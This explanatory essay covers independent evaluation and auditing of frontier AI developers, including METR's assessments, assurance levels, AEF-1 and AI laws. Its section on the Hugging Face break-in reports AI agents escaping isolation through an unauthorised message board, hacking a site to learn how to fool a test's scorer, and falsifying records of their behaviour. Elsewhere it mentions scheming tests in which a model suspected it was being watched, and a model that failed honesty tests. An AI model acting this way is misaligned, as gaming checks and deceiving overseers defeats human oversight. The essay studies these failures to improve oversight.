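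METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies decided which of their unpublished facts could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR openly acknowledges that, in return, it let any company leave the exercise for any reason before approving information for publication, and agreed not to disclose the departure. A fifth company could have joined, read an alarming private report about itself and withdrawn, and the public report would have looked the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but METR could make any withdrawal visible in the next round by naming the participants at the start.

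It also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were redacted without notice. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says it made these choices because it needs good working relationships with the developers.

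Leaving out a claim one cannot defend is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss to readers, because a regulator with limited staff would like to know which of the four companies monitors its agents least carefully. Still, the companies might not have taken part on stricter terms, and all four gave an outsider who could publish without their approval access to their internal models. METR itself thinks later assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

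The *Frontier Risk Report* also drew on METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and OpenAI later allowed a similar test.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

After an incident, investigators can examine what agents did instead of estimating what they might do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, is the fullest outside account of such an incident so far. It covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a hacking test.

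The three investigators' main records were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number on the board in the thousands.) Many of the agents had accidentally been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They pooled what they learned and divided up the work, and one agent took on much of the coordination. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

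The agents' written reasoning suggests that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim. Securing the answers better would therefore not have removed their main reason for breaking in, but checking beforehand that every task was possible might have.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way is likely to leave out agents that used the board but took no part in the attack. After the investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity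 on the board. Any investigator who receives records from the company under investigation could do a similar check.

The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their behaviour. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all small and easy to spot. The investigators found no sign of more elaborate falsification, but a sufficiently good forgery might be undetectable. In October METR urged companies to protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems.

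OpenAI's terms left large gaps in the investigation. On 28 July, the day before the investigators arrived, METR published its view of what such an inquiry should cover. According to The Decoder, the central questions were what "motives" had driven the misbehaviour and how training and working conditions had produced those motives. OpenAI allowed the investigators to study the agents' reasoning but not how the behaviour had arisen in training. The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, its planned repairs and everything after 13 July, a period in which agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and barred even its own researchers from using it. OpenAI never meant to release that model, so a test before public launch would not have covered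 it.

Another weakness was that the AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the activity. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A second analysis by a model from another developer would have been useful. OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

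OpenAI could redact any unpublished information. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues say they mentioned every important redaction. They also admit that, while writing, they considered that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models during the inquiry, worth about $400,000.

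The result is a fairly reliable account of what the agents did in one week of July, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging whether OpenAI has dealt with the cause.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.) Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe the pace had doubled. Anthropic invited METR to check this assessment.

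From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff assessed how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Their evidence, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

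The best published evidence of acceleration is an index that combines many test scores. By METR's estimate, it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An assessor who could test only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

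Both figures have weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They had answered quickly, and one person's speed is a poor guide to a company's, since an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

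METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, the gap between METR and Anthropic is smaller than it first appears. If the rate doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, just short of two. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6. Anthropic also wrote its report before its newest internal models finished training.

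In a review of the August report published the same day, METR said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, so it did not attribute the difference to timing alone. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on colleagues' work, thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. The published range is too wide to settle whether it had. But the threshold is meant to ensure that protections are ready in time, and an estimate this close to it is a good reason to have them in place.

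Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

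One member of the team that made that judgement was discussing a job at Anthropic. In METR's favour, its finding went against Anthropic's published position, and thezvi notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. Anthropic therefore wouldn't necessarily have wanted to suppress the finding, even if it alarms safety researchers.

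McCandlish's worry about a roadmap is reasonable, because publishing the methods could speed up every developer. That is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but some other qualified readers could still see it. A government institute, for example, could read the full report and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena the report.

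### What six people can examine

When Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems in October, it compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks year-round. The comparison suits the daily work, because people who stay learn whom to ask and can watch a problem develop instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

Comparing METR's staff to bank examiners is misleading about power. A bank examiner represents a regulator that can legally demand records and order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic can withdraw the METR staff's access, and their only sanction is to publish. Being able to publish does give them one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings normally stay confidential.

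Critics object that six people cannot examine a company of this size, but hiring more readers would not solve the problem. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August. Six people who each read one decision every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would get through about 360,000 in a month, or fewer than one in 2,700. A team of 60 would still read fewer than one in 270.

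METR made its most useful findings about Anthropic by asking how far training had affected a model's written reasoning, recounting the answers to a survey, and comparing a claim about speed with internal test scores. A few people who know what to ask can do this well without reading everything, provided the company answers honestly.

They are much less able to establish that something rare has not happened. Anthropic's monitoring passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today. Six people could read all of those and judge whether the company responded sensibly, but they would learn nothing about the cases the monitoring missed. If one transcript in 100,000 contained serious misconduct that the monitoring had missed, the team would have to read about 300,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of finding an example. AI could do that reading, with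 the same risk of sympathetic summaries as in the Hugging Face investigation. The team could also have agents misbehave on purpose in controlled tests and count how often the monitoring detected it.

The shortage of people matters more across the industry than inside Anthropic. Placing six people at each of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* would take 24 employees, about half of METR's staff, not counting those needed to investigate incidents or test new models.

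## Reading a finished report and acting on it

Most people who rely on an outside assessment see only the finished report, and often just a paragraph about it in the developer's system card. They can't repeat the tests, but they can judge how much to conclude from the results by asking eight questions.

1. **What exactly does the assessor claim?** Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an "exploratory" test by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation. A high score would support a claim about simulated laboratory work. It would not show that the model could guide a novice through the real thing. It also matters which users the test represents, a point that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* stresses, because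 a result for typical users may not hold for malicious ones.
2. **Which version did they test?** In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one variant of the model refused 2.1% of the requests in a test and another refused them all. The two had the same underlying model but different safeguards.
3. **How much access and time did they have?** SecureBio agreed to five business days with the earlier GPT-6 Astra and received four, according to NPR, so it reduced the scope of its work.
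4. **How hard did they try to get a high score?** Look for good tools, repeated attempts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Without these, a low score is only a minimum.
5. **What did they leave out?** SecureBio tests for biological risks, so its results tell a bank nothing about hacking.
6. **Who could change the text?** Look for redactions and for any statement of what kind of material the developer removed. Ask who controlled the working notes too, since *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer's control over notes and records can undermine an assessment.
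7. **Who paid, and how?** Free use of the developer's models counts.
8. **When does the result stop being valid?** Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days, because developers keep changing filters, tools and instructions. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### A system-card passage as an example

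OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, includes Apollo Research's tests for scheming. The eight questions give these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model rarely misbehaved, but Apollo does not treat this as substantial evidence about its alignment |
| Version | GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| Access and time | Three days, with fast access and visible reasoning for only two |
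| Effort | Thousands of runs in some tests, though the model often remarked that it was being tested |
| Left out | Ordinary work. OpenAI's own staff were the ones who noticed Astra doing badly on real safety research |
| Control of the text | OpenAI publishes the card, so readers should look for a separate account by Apollo |
| Payment | Apollo generally charges a fee, which may not depend on the result |
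| End of validity | For anyone who has moved to GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026, when OpenAI released it |

Apollo saw little scheming from Astra in three days of testing, but the model often suspected it was being tested, so it would be wrong to summarise the result as "Apollo cleared Astra".

Suppose a company wants Astra to pay its suppliers. The passage gives little reason to trust the model with the company's bank account. The company should set limits that work even if the model misbehaves, such as a cap on each payment and a requirement that a person approve every new payee.

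### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, readers can be more confident in the conclusion and depend less on the developer's honesty.

| Level | Typical work | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly by prompting several versions, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety measures | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
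| 2 (moderate) | Months of work with grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs and interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
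| 4 (very high) | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the end of 2025, the best current practice was at level 1, and most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027, but only with a lot of early investment.

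A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A level 2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, checks that the model under audit is the one customers use, and compares the release policy with records of actual decisions. A level 3 auditor sees training runs and safety exceptions as they happen, and someone other than the developer pays for the audit. Level 4 is for parties that expect cheating, as the United States and China might if they had to verify each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

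Some work in 2026 seems to have reached parts of level 2. For example, METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but it examined only that question and not the whole company. No arrangement announced so far appears to meet level 3, because developers still decide what assessors may see.

An audit can also describe the system it examined accurately and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, a developer might control its public chatbot well while an internal model has more access and weaker safeguards. Even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

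Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to wider auditing. Six level 1 audits a year would cost a developer $1.8 million to $3.6 million, and the levy that Koivula and Tlaie propose would raise several times as much from a large developer.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, covers the terms on which evaluators work. Its authors include people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio. According to the summary by Adan and colleagues, a credible independent evaluation needs:

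- freedom to put any question to the model, and ideally access to its internals
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- enough time to be thorough
- the evaluator's own control over scope, methods and the presentation of results.

The developer also must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. A checklist covers each condition. An evaluation could meet all of them and still give only level 1 assurance, for example, if a well-supplied, independent tester examined a single model for a month.

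The checklist is most useful when an evaluator falls short of the standard. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio told readers in its AEF-1 disclosure that it had four with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it had about 15 business days between first access and its final report, though it received the updated versions only in the last week or so.

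Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long but misses conflicts of interest that the medical journal editors' policy covers in about one page. For example, the checklist doesn't cover past consulting work for the developer, though one more question would fix that. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may go easy on a developer now because they hope for access to its next model. A legal right of access could remove that motive, which no checklist can do.

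### Which findings have changed a release

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest documented case of an outside finding that changed a model before release. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and in one of its tests SecureBio asks a model to help get past that screening. One of the variants SecureBio tested lacked the separate filters that normally block such requests, so any refusal had to come from the model itself. Earlier models in OpenAI's series had always refused, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the time.

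SecureBio reported this on 30 October. By 6 November OpenAI had supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, and it released the model on 17 November.

The flaw probably posed little danger to the public, because every variant with full production safeguards refused throughout. The repair matters if an attacker gets past the filters or OpenAI switches them off for trusted customers. A perfect score on the same test also doesn't show whether the model would refuse other kinds of requests. Still, OpenAI's staff either had not noticed the change or had not fixed it until an outsider pointed it out.

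Other decisions relied partly or wholly on the developer's own tests:

| Decision by OpenAI | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Outside review of OpenAI's method | OpenAI changed its testing procedure |
| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's early tests, with some outside expert assessments | OpenAI paused some internal work and tightened security |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI cancelled the October release |
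| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio's finding | OpenAI changed how the model refuses; no known delay |

In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as the result of an internal evaluation, while Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* also mentions outside experts. It is unclear how much the outside experts influenced the pause.

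Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra's release was a much bigger step. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. The cancellation shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over a bad result, but it is not evidence that outside evaluators can force a developer to do so.

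There seems to be no public case in which an outside finding alone stopped or delayed a release. One likely reason is that outside evaluators get access late. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. By then a developer has strong reasons to prefer a quick fix to a delay.

Under OpenAI's published contract terms, SecureBio probably needed permission to describe the flawed variant. Outsiders, including the government institutes, may therefore get flaws fixed more often than the public record shows.

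### What laws and promises require

Laws and voluntary commitments on frontier AI differ in whether they call for an outside assessor or only for disclosure.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessor? | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; applies to companies that sign | Yes, in some circumstances | Assess and reduce the most serious risks |
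| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Similar to the California and New York laws |
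| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Yes | Internal controls, a team to check them, and a board committee |
| Three federal proposals | Not yet law | Yes, chiefly government evaluators | A new regulator that could block dangerous models |

Koivula and Tlaie say the European code sets out when developers need an independent assessment. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Both can be true because the code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. The European Commission is also working out who would qualify as an assessor, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the subject.

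New York's RAISE Act imposes duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says no state had done before (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

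An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as a company's security and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after each major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of the fastest changes.

California's September laws on evaluators do not require developers to hire an evaluator. The governor asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

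**The White House accord.** President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised to have an "independent external auditor" assess their internal controls. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line from the accord that leaves open turning these steps into law. For now there are no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a lenient firm to do a narrow check.

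Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside developers. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

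Requiring an audit may achieve little if nobody has to act on the results, as New York City found with its hiring law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, argued that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. Both claims are plausible. The law has to specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what must happen after a bad result.

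### Does evaluation mainly serve the companies?

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligent AI think outside evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that evaluators designed their work for a world in which regulators make developers act on alarming results. Without such regulators, they say, a company can ignore the findings, and testing uses money and skilled people's time that might have gone into campaigning for regulation.

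The campaigners also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They argue that if experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to prove it safe before they continue. At present, developers may continue until somebody else proves that a particular model is dangerous. Even a careful evaluator cannot prove that a model is safe, and the UK AISI does not claim to certify any system as safe.

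Evaluators may lend developers credibility. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, lists building confidence in safety claims among the purposes of outside assessment. But developers decide who gets access and on what terms, and many evaluators come from the same professional and social circles as developers' staff. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The public may still take an evaluator's silence as a sign that all is well.

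Defenders of evaluation reply that lawmakers can hardly require tests that nobody knows how to do, and that working methods and experienced organisations make a future law easier to pass and enforce. They add that people who understand a specialised industry have often worked in it, as with financial regulators. Evaluators have also been open about their lack of power. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

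The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues after an unwelcome finding, and direct contact with the developer's board. It also asks for several organisations to work inside each company and be free to publish their disagreements. The critics would probably welcome these remedies. The signatories want terms like these "standardized, codified, and enforced", and describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight.

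The release decisions support part of each side's argument. SecureBio's finding led to a repair within a week, which shows that outside evaluation can change what a developer does. But OpenAI had good reason to make such a quick repair, and the example does not show what a developer would do if an outsider found a problem that took six months to fix. When OpenAI cancelled a release, it acted on its own tests and could have decided otherwise.

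The objection about the burden of proof concerns the rule for acting on a test result. In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out a critical ability, without waiting for proof that the model had it. A regulator could apply the same rule to an outside organisation's tests. No US regulator yet does so routinely, as the campaigners say, and a developer can abandon a rule it set for itself.

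It is much harder to tell whether evaluation has delayed regulation, because nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done if the evaluators had become campaigners instead. The White House accord, which gives outside auditors a central role, fits the critics' account. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes it as an attempt to address public concern while avoiding new government rules. The Illinois law and the federal proposals fit the defenders' account, since both would be hard to carry out without people who know how to test frontier models.

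Lawmakers could forbid the release of a frontier model until an outside assessor has had the final version for 20 business days. This modest change would give evaluators more power without requiring anyone to prove a model safe. SecureBio received the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November, so the rule would have delayed the release from 17 November to early December. SecureBio could have used the extra time to check whether the model still refused when requests were reworded.
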